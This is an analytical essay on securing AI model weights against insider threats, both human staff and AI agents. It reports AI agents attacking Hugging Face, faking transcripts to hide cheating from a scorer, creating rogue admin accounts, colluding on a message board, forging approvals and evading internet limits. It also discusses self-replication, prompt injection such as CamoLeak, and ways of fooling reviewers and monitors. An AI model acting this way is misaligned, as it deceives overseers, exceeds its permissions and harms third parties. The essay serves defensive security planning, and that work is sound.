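Deterrence worked badly in July, and may even have backfired. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, but a model cannot be imprisoned. The agents responded only to the prospect of being caught by the scorer. They expected it to disqualify cheats, so they tried to hide their cheating. At least a fifth of the agents METR studied showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. RAND advises companies to tell staff about monitoring so that they behave better. In July, the expectation of a check kept agents working on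 the problem for days when they already had the answer. Agents might react differently to a warning about a security team, but a company shouldn't assume that a warning will restrain an agent as it would an employee.

Employees who steal secrets may want money, hold a grudge or be under pressure from a foreign government, and a background check can find signs of each. The agents in July were trying to complete a task. OpenAI's July disclosure (2026) said that they were trying to get the test's solutions, while METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. In either case, the motive came from an assignment that looked harmless to the people who gave it, and investigating the model's history would not have revealed it. Goals also spread between agents. One agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure and paused. Another then posted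 "GO" on the board, with a six-minute deadline. However, agents write down their motives far more often than human thieves do.

The agents left little time to respond. On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03 UTC. Agents were reading the 956 secrets by 14:43 and had full control of the machine running their container by 15:59. OpenAI began stopping the runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. That would be a quick response to a dishonest employee, but it was too slow to keep the agents from taking over the machine. Screening people every six months is useless on this timescale. A fixed delay before sensitive changes take effect, which RAND requires at SL4, would slow an agent as much as a person if the agent could not switch it off.

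A human insider who wants help has to approach colleagues, any of whom might report the request. If one AI agent is willing to help, others running on the same model probably are too. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack on Hugging Face began, and over 90 percent of them quickly joined in. The agents also often understood one another's terse messages immediately, perhaps because they were copies of the same model with similar tasks. In terms of risk, the 700 agents were therefore closer to one insider who could do 700 things at once than to 700 separate insiders.

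Companies have much better records of agents than of employees. METR had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full chain of thought, but many ran to millions of tokens, and nobody could read them all. The investigators used about $400,000 worth of free computing to have GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them. They warn that the model made errors and that they could not rule out deception, since it had taken part in the attack. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained false entries, because agents had found a way to make one command appear in the record while another ran. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but it couldn't exclude subtler ones.

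An agent's access is in some respects easier to revoke than an employee's. A company can stop every copy of a model and lock away its weights, as OpenAI did, whereas a dismissed employee keeps their knowledge. But agents can leave behind ways to get back in. OpenAI's responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that models had created, and material left by the July attackers had already let agents on another model back in. On 29 July, six days after OpenAI had reportedly shut down the whole family of research models, it found another checkpoint still in use. Stopping a model also stops its work, which becomes a greater loss as a company hands over more of its research.

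### Tests with the safeguards off

One can reasonably object to drawing conclusions about security from this, because OpenAI had removed the safeguards on purpose, people had told the agents to hack something, and many of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI found that the review system it offers its coding customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. That finding comes from the company's own preliminary experiments, but it would be surprising if safeguards made no difference.

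Still, similar behaviour had already appeared in training runs with harmless tasks. On 8 May an agent that had to complete a spreadsheet tried and failed to reach the internet through the package server. The first note, four days later, came from an agent that needed a protein database file. Nobody had asked either agent to attack anything, and nobody asked the agents in July to attack Hugging Face. The July agents were told to use only the intended weakness and warned that other approaches would fail. According to METR's reading of their reasoning, they recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, and joined because they expected it to help the other agents. An early account in Fortune had suggested instead that the models might not have considered what they were doing to be cheating.

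The objection also matters less for protecting weights than for protecting customers. Safeguards such as filters and reviews protect a company's public products, but training, testing and research often happen without them. RAND worries about stray copies of the weights in these settings. If agents behave worse there, a company that wants to protect its weights has to plan for that behaviour.

Similar incidents have happened outside OpenAI. In July, an agent attempted a supply-chain attack during the UK AI Security Institute's tests, and METR mentions reports of other companies' agents setting up improvised message boards. The institute's case was also a test, so it adds little evidence about how agents behave in ordinary work. The Anthropic case is better evidence of that, because sub-agents ran without permission checks and one of them deleted other people's jobs.

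### Hijacked, overzealous and self-copying agents

An AI agent could endanger model weights if an outsider controls it, if it pursues its task too far, or if it tries to copy itself. The evidence is much stronger for some of these risks than for others.

Outsiders have already used other people's agents to steal, as when the attackers who altered the Nx package in 2025 got coding agents to search their victims' machines. The July incident involved no outsider, but it exposed a weakness that an outsider could use. METR notes that agents may have treated requests on the message board as instructions, and OpenAI found that they did not consistently distrust goals that came from other agents. Anyone able to write to such a board could probably have given the agents orders. A hijacked agent is also the most likely of the three to go after weights, because whoever controls it may want them.

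Agents that go too far in pursuit of a task are by far the best documented kind of AI insider. They have no particular use for weights, since a copy of the model would not have helped anyone fool the scorer, but they could leak them by moving files carelessly. In July, agents copied private Hugging Face data into public datasets because these were convenient places to store and share it. If an agent did the same with a weight file, anyone could download it. OpenAI believes it contributed to this behaviour by giving agents tasks with no safe way to give up. This suggests a simple precaution, which is not to penalise an agent for reporting that a task is impossible.

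The evidence on agents copying their own weights comes from experiments. Pistillo and colleagues cite a 2024 paper on models that tried to do so in research settings, and a 2026 paper titled *Language models can autonomously hack and self-replicate*. OpenAI describes no such attempt in July, though by then the agents had some of the means, including control of a rented machine outside OpenAI that they used as a base. But an agent usually runs its commands on a different computer from the one that holds its weights, so it would still need to break into that second computer, copy out hundreds of gigabytes and find hardware able to run the model. A company still has reason to prepare for this, because it could no longer switch the model off once it was running elsewhere.

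### What could replace vetting and deterrence

Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing a model in the environment where it will work, then monitoring it continuously and blocking harmful actions. They also recommend deciding in advance which behaviours disqualify a model from access and how to withdraw that access. To protect model weights, a company would have to apply these measures to every model version and set-up that can access them, including prototypes.

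Such a programme relies heavily on monitoring that depends on models writing down what they are doing. In July, the agents worked hard to falsify the record of their actions but wrote out their reasoning with little attempt to disguise it. METR isn't sure why. One possibility is that OpenAI tries not to train its models on their chain of thought, so they have had little reason to hide anything there. A company that penalised models for suspicious reasoning might teach them to conceal it. The controls closest to the weights therefore have to work even when nobody can tell what an agent is trying to do.

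## Fewer people with access, each able to do more

An AI company that hands work to agents may need fewer employees with access to its model weights. RAND's advice is based on the assumption that fewer people with access means less insider risk, and automation can certainly reduce the chance that someone with access turns against the company. But agents also make that person more capable, so the net effect depends on what the company lets each remaining employee do.

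### The arithmetic of a smaller staff

Suppose, for illustration, that each person with access has a 0.1 percent chance per year of betraying the organization, whether for money, out of resentment or under threat. If these betrayals are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* people betrays it in a year is 1 − 0.999^*n*, which is about 63 percent for 1,000 people and about 5 percent for 50.

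| People with access | At least one turns within a year | At least one turns within five years | At least two turn in the same year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 99% | 26% |
| 100 | 10% | 39% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 5% | 22% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 2% | 10% | 0.02% |

The lower three rows are based on RAND's caps on how many people may run code near the weights, work with them directly or copy them. The right-hand column matters for dual authorisation because two colluding employees can defeat it. Cutting access from 1,000 people to 50 makes it about 13 times less likely that at least one of them is a traitor, and more than 200 times less likely that at least two are.

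A company can also vet 50 people far more thoroughly than 1,000. If better vetting halved each person's chance of turning against the company, the yearly risk from 50 people would fall to about 2.5 percent.

The weak point in this calculation is that it fixes each person's yearly chance of turning at 0.1 percent. An attacker who knows that only 50 people can reach the weights will concentrate on them. To bring the yearly risk back to 63 percent, each person's chance of turning would have to rise twentyfold, to 2 percent. A rise that large seems unlikely if the main causes are debt and resentment, which have little to do with how many colleagues have access, but it is more plausible if a foreign intelligence service is choosing whom to approach. The same service might approach several colleagues. They would then not turn independently, and the right-hand column would be too optimistic.

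Companies may keep everyone's access and use the agents to move faster, rather than reduce the number of people with access. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", according to a Reuters story in The Indian Express. However, one person familiar with the matter told Reuters that in August OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to work on security infrastructure.

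If a company goes from 1,000 people with access to 50 by dismissing the rest, it creates 950 former employees who know how its systems work, some of them angry. In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added former employees to RAND's list of attack vectors because so much of an AI company's knowledge is in its researchers' heads. Former employees can no longer open a weight file, but they can tell an attacker where it is and who guards it. Removing people's access while keeping them employed avoids most of this risk.

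### What one person can do with agents

The calculation so far covers only whether someone turns, but a thief also has to succeed. Suppose a company has 1,000 people with access, each with a narrow job, and only one in 20 of those who turn could get the weights out. The chance of a theft in a year is then about 5 percent. Now suppose that 50 people remain and agents make each of them certain to succeed if they turn. The chance is again about 5 percent, so removing 950 people has not reduced the risk.

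A company that limits outbound data should never be close to the extreme case where a theft is certain to succeed, but agents could plausibly raise the odds in several ways. RAND puts insiders in the same class as criminal groups, OC3, assuming that an insider has far fewer resources and less expertise than a team of ten professional hackers but much better access. An employee with hundreds of agents has that access and something like the resources and expertise of the team. A researcher who knows nothing about network security could ask agents to map the storage systems, read the access rules and look for a gap. The company's agents might refuse or report the request, but the employee could describe each step as ordinary maintenance.

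Supervision also becomes harder. RAND's measures against insiders include software that learns how each account normally behaves and flags departures from it. This works well for an engineer who opens the same few repositories every week, but less well for one whose agents touch hundreds of systems, and different ones from day to day, because a theft is easier to hide among so much varied activity. Colleagues also notice less when each is busy directing agents and nobody else works on the same system.

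A small staff also makes some of the usual checks impractical. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend mandatory holidays and job rotation for companies that face state attackers, because fraud or theft often comes to light when the person responsible is away and somebody else does their job. A company that has cut a team of 20 to one engineer and a set of agents may have nobody else who can do the job, and it may hesitate to suspend that engineer on a suspicion. Agents could cover during the holiday, but the absent engineer may have written their instructions.

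Automation conflicts more deeply with compartmentalisation, the practice of dividing sensitive work so that nobody sees all of it. RAND's 2026 report makes this the main defence against employees whom a state has planted. At its strictest level, no one may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, which the report calls particularly challenging because AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. The appeal of automation, however, is that one person can run work that used to take several teams. A company that divides 50 people evenly among ten compartments has five in each, but if it wants each person to direct work across all ten, all 50 will know everything.

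### What recent insiders did

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology on behalf of China. According to *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*, the U.S. Department of Justice's announcement of the original charges, Ding had secretly worked for two Chinese companies while at Google. A 2025 indictment described him uploading technical information and leaving to start a company, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite it as an example of the risk from former employees. He did not need an AI tool to find or interpret the files he took.

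The OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors charged in October 2026 is accused of secretly installing an audio recorder at the company. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) summarises the criminal complaint. On about 30 September, OpenAI staff found the encrypted recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, in a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI concluded that it had been there for about two days. Security cameras had recorded the engineer near the room on several dates, though he had no authority to enter it or join its meetings, which often dealt with unpublished research and the company's strategy.

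Prosecutors also allege that he prepared by repeatedly asking an internal "productivity tool" about building addresses, meeting rooms, their capacities and calendars, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), a blog post on the US Attorney's press release. The court filing alleges that he used the staff AI tool to find documents on executives' trips to Saudi Arabia, and says that a member of the Saudi royal family was trying to recruit him for an AI venture. According to Cybernews' *OpenAI bugging suspect reportedly in contact with Saudi royal*, the filing does not say whether the royal directed any recording.

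The engineer has pleaded not guilty to the only charge, intercepting oral communications. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports that in November prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence of espionage or trade-secret theft. A week later, a prosecutor told the court that investigators had found 540 recordings on one of his devices, dozens of them of OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on his computer. The judge released him on a $1 million bond, saying "there is no spy story that we are talking about right now". His trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

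Even if every allegation is true, the case is only modest evidence that assistants make insiders more dangerous. The engineer may have had ordinary permission to see each calendar and document, and a patient person could have found them with a normal search. An assistant would have saved him time and spared him from asking colleagues, who might have wondered why he wanted to know. It also left a record of his questions that prosecutors can now cite. OpenAI says its internal AI models helped identify him, and that it has no indication he improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data.

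Another pending case involves an alleged theft that took little technology. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Googlers Charged With Stealing Phone Processor Secrets* (2026) reports that in February 2026 prosecutors announced charges against two former Google engineers and one engineer's husband, who are accused of stealing secrets about the processor in Google's Pixel phones. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that the defendants photographed screens by hand to avoid detection. Google's security systems had nonetheless flagged one of them.

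Nobody could steal weights by photographing a screen, because if each photograph captured five kilobytes of text, a 500-gigabyte model would take 100 million photographs. An insider would have to send the weights over a network or carry them out on a storage device, and both are easier to block than a phone camera. Documents matter to weight security because an insider can learn from them how to steal the weights.

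Internal discussions help outsiders as well. In 2023 a hacker broke into OpenAI and took details about GPT-4. OpenAI said the hacker had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company, so any employee's account would probably have been enough. If a company gives only 50 people access to its weights but lets every employee read discussions about them, an attacker can still read those discussions by compromising any one of its employees.

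### Assistants that can read more than their users

An internal assistant can undo a company's access limits even when nobody means harm. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that coding assistants and research automation systems might show people information they are not authorised to see. They report that security staff at leading AI companies regard this as a growing concern.

An AI assistant can leak information between projects when it has broader permissions than any one user. Suppose a company has ten confidential projects, each open to 50 employees, and gives an assistant access to all ten so that it can help everyone. An engineer on one project asks how to speed up a training job. The assistant finds the best answer in another project's code and suggests it. The engineer has now learned a technique from a repository they could not have opened, and that repository's log contains only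 a routine read by the assistant.

The head-count calculation then understates the company's risk. Fifty people have formal permission to see the project, which gives a 5 percent yearly chance that at least one of them betrays the company. If 1,000 employees can get the same information by asking the assistant, that chance is 63 percent. An insider can also extract the information deliberately, by asking many innocent-looking questions and piecing together the answers.

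The obvious remedy is to apply the user's own permissions to the assistant. When an engineer asks a question, the assistant searches with the engineer's identity, and before any text reaches the language model, the search system removes documents the engineer could not open. Telling the model to keep certain documents secret is much weaker, because users can often persuade a model to reveal text it has just been given. For an agent on a narrow task, the same filter can also remove whatever the task does not need.

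This remedy works for documents that an assistant looks up, but not for documents in its training data. Once a model has learned from a confidential repository, the information is mixed into its weights, and there is no separate file whose permissions the system could check. RAND's report therefore recommends controlling which confidential techniques go into training data, starting at the second of its five levels. A company that wants an assistant to know a secret project's code well would have to train a separate copy for that project's staff.

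Someone also has to prevent attackers from using the assistant's access. In 2025 researchers demonstrated CamoLeak, a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat, an assistant that answers questions about code. An attacker could use prompt injection to make Copilot send out source code and secrets from a victim's private repositories, including keys for Amazon's cloud service. Copilot had legitimate access to those repositories because the victim did. Restricting an assistant to its user's permissions would not have stopped the attack, but it would have limited the loss to what that user could read.

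They also would not have changed much in the OpenAI case if the calendars and travel documents were open to all staff. An assistant that follows its user's permissions protects documents only as well as those permissions do, and they are often broad. A company that deploys an assistant therefore has to review who can read what, and assume that anyone will find a document they are allowed to open.

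### Vetting those who remain

If 50 people hold this much access, it matters a great deal whom the company picks. RAND's 2026 report has a separate scale of insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) for protecting know-how, matched to the same five classes of attacker as the levels for weights. It adds these measures for staff:

| Level | Main additions for staff |
|---|---|
| ISL2 | Security training, formal exit procedures, protected channels for whistleblowers |
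| ISL3 | Screening of new hires, spot checks, monitoring for unusual behaviour |
| ISL4 | Reporting of relationships, strict rules on foreign travel, mandatory holidays and rotation, review of publications, screening on leaving secure workspaces |
| ISL5 | Government clearance or an equivalent check, no remote work, travel restrictions, living quarters on site |

These measures are meant to protect ideas, and some would be excessive for weights, which a company can lock in one place. But the people who direct agents near the weights will usually know the ideas too. Many of the measures are also far easier to impose on a small group. An AI company might persuade 50 researchers to live on site, but it could not house 1,000 there and expect to keep them.

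Ordinary screening looks for past trouble, and the people a state would most like to recruit may have none. According to Hindustan Times' *Arrested OpenAI engineer was in touch with a member of Saudi royal*, the OpenAI engineer earned a base salary of $385,000 plus substantial equity, so a check of his finances probably would not have raised concern. Prosecutors say that a Saudi royal repeatedly tried to recruit him during 2025 and 2026, and that he replied that he would not leave until his stock vested. Being recruited by a foreign organisation is not a crime, and people in AI often receive such offers. But a rule requiring staff to report such relationships, which RAND introduces only at ISL4, might have prompted a conversation with the company's security team.

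SL3 covers "insider threats" by name, so a company that reaches it can fairly say that it has defences against insiders. But SL3 addresses insiders such as a disgruntled senior researcher acting mostly alone. RAND deals with "sophisticated insider threats, including planted operatives" at ISL4, where it relies on compartments that still work if an operative is hired. A company's claim to protect weights against insiders therefore means little unless it says whether those insiders include people working for a state. AI agents make this distinction less clear, since they can give a lone researcher some of the skills that a state would otherwise have to supply.

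Private vetting probably cannot close the gap. An employer can check references, criminal records and debts, but it cannot see what an intelligence service knows about a candidate, and a state that trains its own applicants will make sure those records are clean. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call government-style clearance a more direct defence against planted staff, "though still imperfect", and think that companies may need government help to reach the top two levels. The experts they consulted mostly agreed that personnel security was a priority, but disagreed about whether it was worth the harm to productivity and company culture. Automation might reduce that disagreement if the strictest rules applied to only a few dozen people. But a clearance system takes years to set up, so a company would have to start before it knew how many staff it would still need alongside its agents.

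## Relying on AI agents to review changes and run systems

Even carefully vetted employees protect model weights only if they understand what they approve, and RAND's approval rules partly depend on that understanding. Agents produce more changes than people can read, and staff who let agents run the systems may eventually lose the ability to run them themselves.

### More changes than people can read

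Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which colleagues can read, comment on and approve before it is merged into the shared code. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized business software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company put no limit on AI spending. It gave the researchers its records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

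Developers adopted AI at different times, so the researchers could compare each developer's output before and after adoption, relative to colleagues whose AI use had not changed in the same months. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. AI probably didn't cause all of this increase. The main estimate of its effect, which removes changes that affected the whole company in a given month, is 1.46 times. Reviewers still have to handle the full increase.

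The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that got at least one human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that got an AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Human reviews with a written comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent of pull requests, while human approvals without comment stayed at about half. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

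The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91 to 85 percent, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. After merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. The researchers read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that such measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

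The study did not measure security, and revert rates are a poor proxy for it. Engineers revert a change when it breaks something, but a malicious change to the access rules may break nothing. A mistake that gives an account too many permissions can go unnoticed for the same reason. The company could have opened several new routes to sensitive data during those 28 months without affecting the published figures.

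One company proves little about others, but public code shows a similar decline in human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that in repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects, human comments per thousand lines of code fell for every kind of pull request, including those with no trace of AI. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 61 percent of about 33,600 agent-written pull requests in popular open-source projects had no recorded review, though a maintainer may have read some of them without leaving a comment. Leading AI companies keep most of their important code private and may review it more strictly. They also have more code to review than before, since the typical Anthropic engineer now merges eight times as much per day as in 2024.

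Anthropic trains models in reinforcement learning environments, which are sets of automatically scored tasks, and checks them for flaws that would reward cheating. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to rule on each flag, and some reviewers wrongly dismissed flags as false alarms. In April the company froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of them. Those flaws affected how models behaved and did not expose any weights, but a backlog of flagged changes to access rules would put reviewers under the same pressure.

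### Approving by habit

Coding agents also ask for approval while they work. By default, Claude Code used to ask before running a command or modifying a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue," in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission requests. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless. The company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, in which the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

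The company was testing its own product, and it published the results to justify replacing most requests with an automatic check. The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own systems at risk, so an engineer guarding real model weights would probably be more careful. But the decline over a session is harder to dismiss, because the testers' incentives stayed the same while their attention fell.

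Users do look closely at some requests, rejecting 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for tasks. This may be partly because people disagree with plans more often than with commands. But plans are also easy to read and come up only occasionally, whereas requests to run a command may interrupt someone dozens of times a day. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything.

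A company protecting weights can therefore expect approvers to make better decisions if it asks them to make fewer. Suppose one in a hundred of Anthropic's 30,000 concurrent agents needed one sensitive approval a day. Under dual authorisation, these 300 requests would require 600 decisions, or 30 a day for each of 20 approvers. That is a heavy load if each decision requires reading code, and approvers would soon be tempted to have an AI model read it for them.

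### Two approvals, one summary

An AI summary can defeat dual authorisation without anyone breaking the rule. Suppose, for illustration, that each reviewer catches 90 percent of bad requests and that their mistakes are independent. The chance that both miss one is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. Now suppose that both read the same AI-written summary, which misleads them completely 5 percent of the time. They miss all of those requests and 1 percent of the rest:

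0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595, or about 6 percent.

Adding a third reviewer who reads the same summary lowers this only to about 5.1 percent, because reviewers who see only the summary can't catch what it hides. Having one person read the change itself helps far more.

| What the two reviewers read | Missed if a summary misleads 5% of the time | Missed if a summary misleads 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
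| Both read the change itself | 1% | 1% |
| One reads the change, the other a summary | 1.5% | 5.5% |
| Each reads a summary by a different model | 2.1% | 30% |
| Both read the same summary | 6% | 50.5% |

These numbers are invented, and the third row assumes that the two models make unrelated mistakes. The right-hand column matters because an attacker chooses which request to submit. A model that misleads reviewers 5 percent of the time on ordinary changes may do so much more often on a change written to fool it, for example through prompt injection in a code comment. An attacker who can obtain the same model can also test changes on it until one gets a harmless-looking summary.

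The 90 percent figure is also generous. If two people each caught 13.6 percent of bad requests, the rate for Anthropic's testers, they would together miss about three-quarters of them, even if their mistakes were independent.

Anthropic's experiment also gives a rough test of whether a person and a model miss dangerous commands independently. The automatic check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers rejected six of the 116 it let through, compared with the roughly 16 they would have rejected at their average rate. They seem to have been worse than usual at catching what the check had missed. The sample is small, but it suggests that a tired human reviewer adds less to an automatic one than their separate catch rates imply.

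Two approvers who rely on the same summary can both miss an error in it. A similar weakness contributed to the grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* near Nantucket in 1995. More than a day earlier, the cable to its GPS antenna had come loose. The receiver switched to estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading, and the officers kept plotting those estimates. An alarm was supposed to sound if the GPS position differed from the autopilot's own estimate, but both now came from the same instruments, so it never sounded.

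An approval also provides little protection if an agent can fake it from a second account, as one did in the UK AI Security Institute's July test. Dual authorisation therefore needs both approvers to confirm on a device that no agent can operate, such as a hardware key that a person has to touch. This prevents forged approvals, but approvers can still confirm a change without reading it.

### When agents have to stop

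Staff who rarely do a task without agents may forget how. Sustained reliance on AI can erode the ability to evaluate, debug and check code, according to research cited by He and colleagues. Evidence about frontier companies is more indirect. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the company's coding agent, Codex, produces 99.8 percent of the AI output generated inside OpenAI each week. This is a share of AI output, not of all work, so it doesn't show that staff have lost any skill, but switching agents off would remove nearly all the AI help they now use.

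Losing the agents would do the most harm during an emergency. Anthropic estimates that Claude diagnosed the company's crashing training jobs far faster than a person would have. If that is right, engineers who had just switched off their agents because they suspected them would face an outage several times longer, while an intruder could still be inside their systems.

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show part of this cost. After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped its most capable models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the jobs one by one to decide which could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research". A significant number of jobs involving its Astra model were still on hold in mid-August. The company also paused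 reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

A second pause came in September, after an agent in a training run got around internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the pause covered training, evaluation and tool-based use of OpenAI's most capable models. It presumably stopped employees from using those models as agents, though they may have been able to switch to older ones. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

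Anthropic's pauses were narrower. It stopped outside cyber tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its internal ones, and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It has not reported switching off the agents its staff use every day. So neither company has shown publicly what happens when people must keep everything running without any agents.

The September incident also shows how long people can take to stop a run, even under the 30-minute rule OpenAI announced in August. *גם ההגנות לא הספיקו*, an article on the Israeli news site ynet, reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within about 15 minutes and that someone acknowledged it about three minutes later. The automatic stop did not work as expected, and staff were confused about whether to end the run. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the acknowledgement. The article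 does not attribute the delay to the cost of stopping, but a team has a reason to seek more certainty before interrupting an expensive run. An attacker can exploit that reluctance, or cause enough false alarms to strengthen it.

OpenAI has since made it faster to stop a model. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, every research job now has an identifier, and the software that runs the model must get permission from a central service before it generates a response. Once someone decides to stop a job, the model halts within 35 seconds. If the service fails or an attacker disables it, all requests to the models covered by this rule stop until the service recovers.

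Making agents stop when their off switch breaks is a sensible default for security, since an attacker can't keep them running by breaking it. But one fault can then stop many agents at once, including any that engineers would have used to repair it, so the people responsible for the off switch need to be able to fix it by hand.

### When the safeguards get in the way

A company can also lose the use of AI models without switching them off. After the July intrusion, Hugging Face staff first tried to work out what the attackers had touched by sending a log of more than 17,000 events to leading models through commercial APIs. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the providers' safeguards blocked these requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker.

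Hugging Face staff then ran GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, on the company's own machines. This also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials in-house. The work took hours, but the company says it would usually take days. It advises other companies to have a capable model vetted and ready to run on their own infrastructure before an incident.

Filters would rarely hinder an AI company, since it can run its own models without them. But the best available model may be the one under suspicion, as GPT-5.6 Sol was when METR used it to analyse the July transcripts. A backup model from another developer would avoid this if staff had already tested it, connected it to the logs and isolated it from the systems they were investigating, though it might be less capable.

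### What it costs to keep people capable

He and colleagues recommend planning review capacity as carefully as coding capacity, and deciding in advance which pull requests may skip human review. A natural way to decide this for weights is by how close a change comes to them. Two people would review every change to code that runs with access to the weights, or to the rules on who can access them. Automated review could handle most of the rest.

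This works only if the first group stays small. If 50 qualified reviewers each gave three thorough reviews a month, the rate at which the median reviewer in He's study wrote comments, they could cover 75 changes a month with two readers each. They could surely do more if the company made time for it, but their capacity could not grow eightfold every two years. A company may therefore have to limit how fast its most sensitive code changes. SL4 already requires a 24-hour wait for such changes, so careful reading would delay them less than it would ordinary code. An attacker may try to hide a harmful change in low-priority code that a sensitive program loads, so the ranking has to account for what sensitive programs load. An agent that writes a change should not also rank it.

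Companies can test whether reviewers are paying attention by planting dangerous requests, as Anthropic did in its experiment, and counting how many the reviewers catch. The planted requests must never be able to run, and reviewers will resent the tests if managers use them to punish people. But the tests would give a company a measured catch rate to replace the 90 percent assumed above.

Giving each reviewer a summary from a different model makes it less likely that both summaries leave out the same problem, though how much less is uncertain because models trained on similar data may share blind spots. The lab would also have to either show sensitive code to a competitor's service or run a weaker open-weight model in-house. On the illustrative figures above, having one reviewer read the change itself is safer and takes only that person's time.

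Rehearsals are the most direct way to keep manual skills. A company could switch off agents on one cluster for a day while staff restart a training run, replace credentials and rebuild a server from written instructions. OpenAI would lose considerable work this way, because its agents do more hours of research work than people, and managers would be tempted to skip rehearsals in busy months. Rehearsing on one cluster at a time limits the lost work, and the first few attempts would probably reveal instructions that only an agent could follow.

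People also need emergency accounts that work when the agent platform and the usual login system are down. These accounts normally rely on credentials that staff keep offline, for instance on hardware keys in a safe. They create a new route to the weights, which goes against the SL3 practice of letting permissions lapse. A company can reduce this risk by letting the accounts stop jobs and lock storage, but not read or copy the stored data. Restoring access afterwards could still require two people.

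Someone also needs clear authority to use these accounts. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes that both technical staff and leaders should be able to trigger an emergency pause. The proposal concerns a hypothetical government-run project, but it addresses the confusion at OpenAI in September. If the engineer on call may stop a run without asking anyone and won't be blamed for a false alarm, there is less to discuss before acting. The company will lose some research time to unnecessary stops. Saving checkpoints more often would reduce that loss but create more copies of the weights to protect.

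## Outbound data limits when agents produce large volumes of text

Reviewers miss things, so an intruder or a rogue agent may gain full control of a server that holds model weights. The thief must still move the weights out, usually over a network. A hard cap on outgoing data slows this step even if no one has noticed the theft. If the only link out of a data centre carries 100 gigabytes a day, copying out a two-terabyte model takes at least 20 days, however skilled the thief is.

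A cap on outbound data is useful only if the company's legitimate traffic fits under it, which is harder when AI agents write text around the clock.

### Where the idea came from and who uses it

Ryan Greenblatt argued for a cap on outbound data in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (February 2024). He suggested that an AI company might set the cap low enough to keep the weights from leaving and still serve its customers. He reasoned that a company's best model might write roughly as many tokens over its lifetime as it has weights. If customers wanted far more text than that, the company would probably do better to spend the money training a stronger model.

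As an extreme case, Greenblatt imagined a future model with 100 terabytes of weights that writes a short book for every person on Earth. With very optimistic compression, the eight billion books would be 10 terabytes. He expected the cap to work less well for cheaper models, which companies use to produce much more text. A reply in the LessWrong discussion of *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* calls it a "core assumption" of the method that the weights and the outflow are similar in scale.

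Greenblatt, who said he was not a security expert, estimated about a 25 percent chance that a cap on outbound data could cheaply rule out theft over the network, and about a 60 percent chance that it would be a useful line of defence. Neither estimate covers a thief who carries out a storage drive or runs the model on the company's own machines without taking it.

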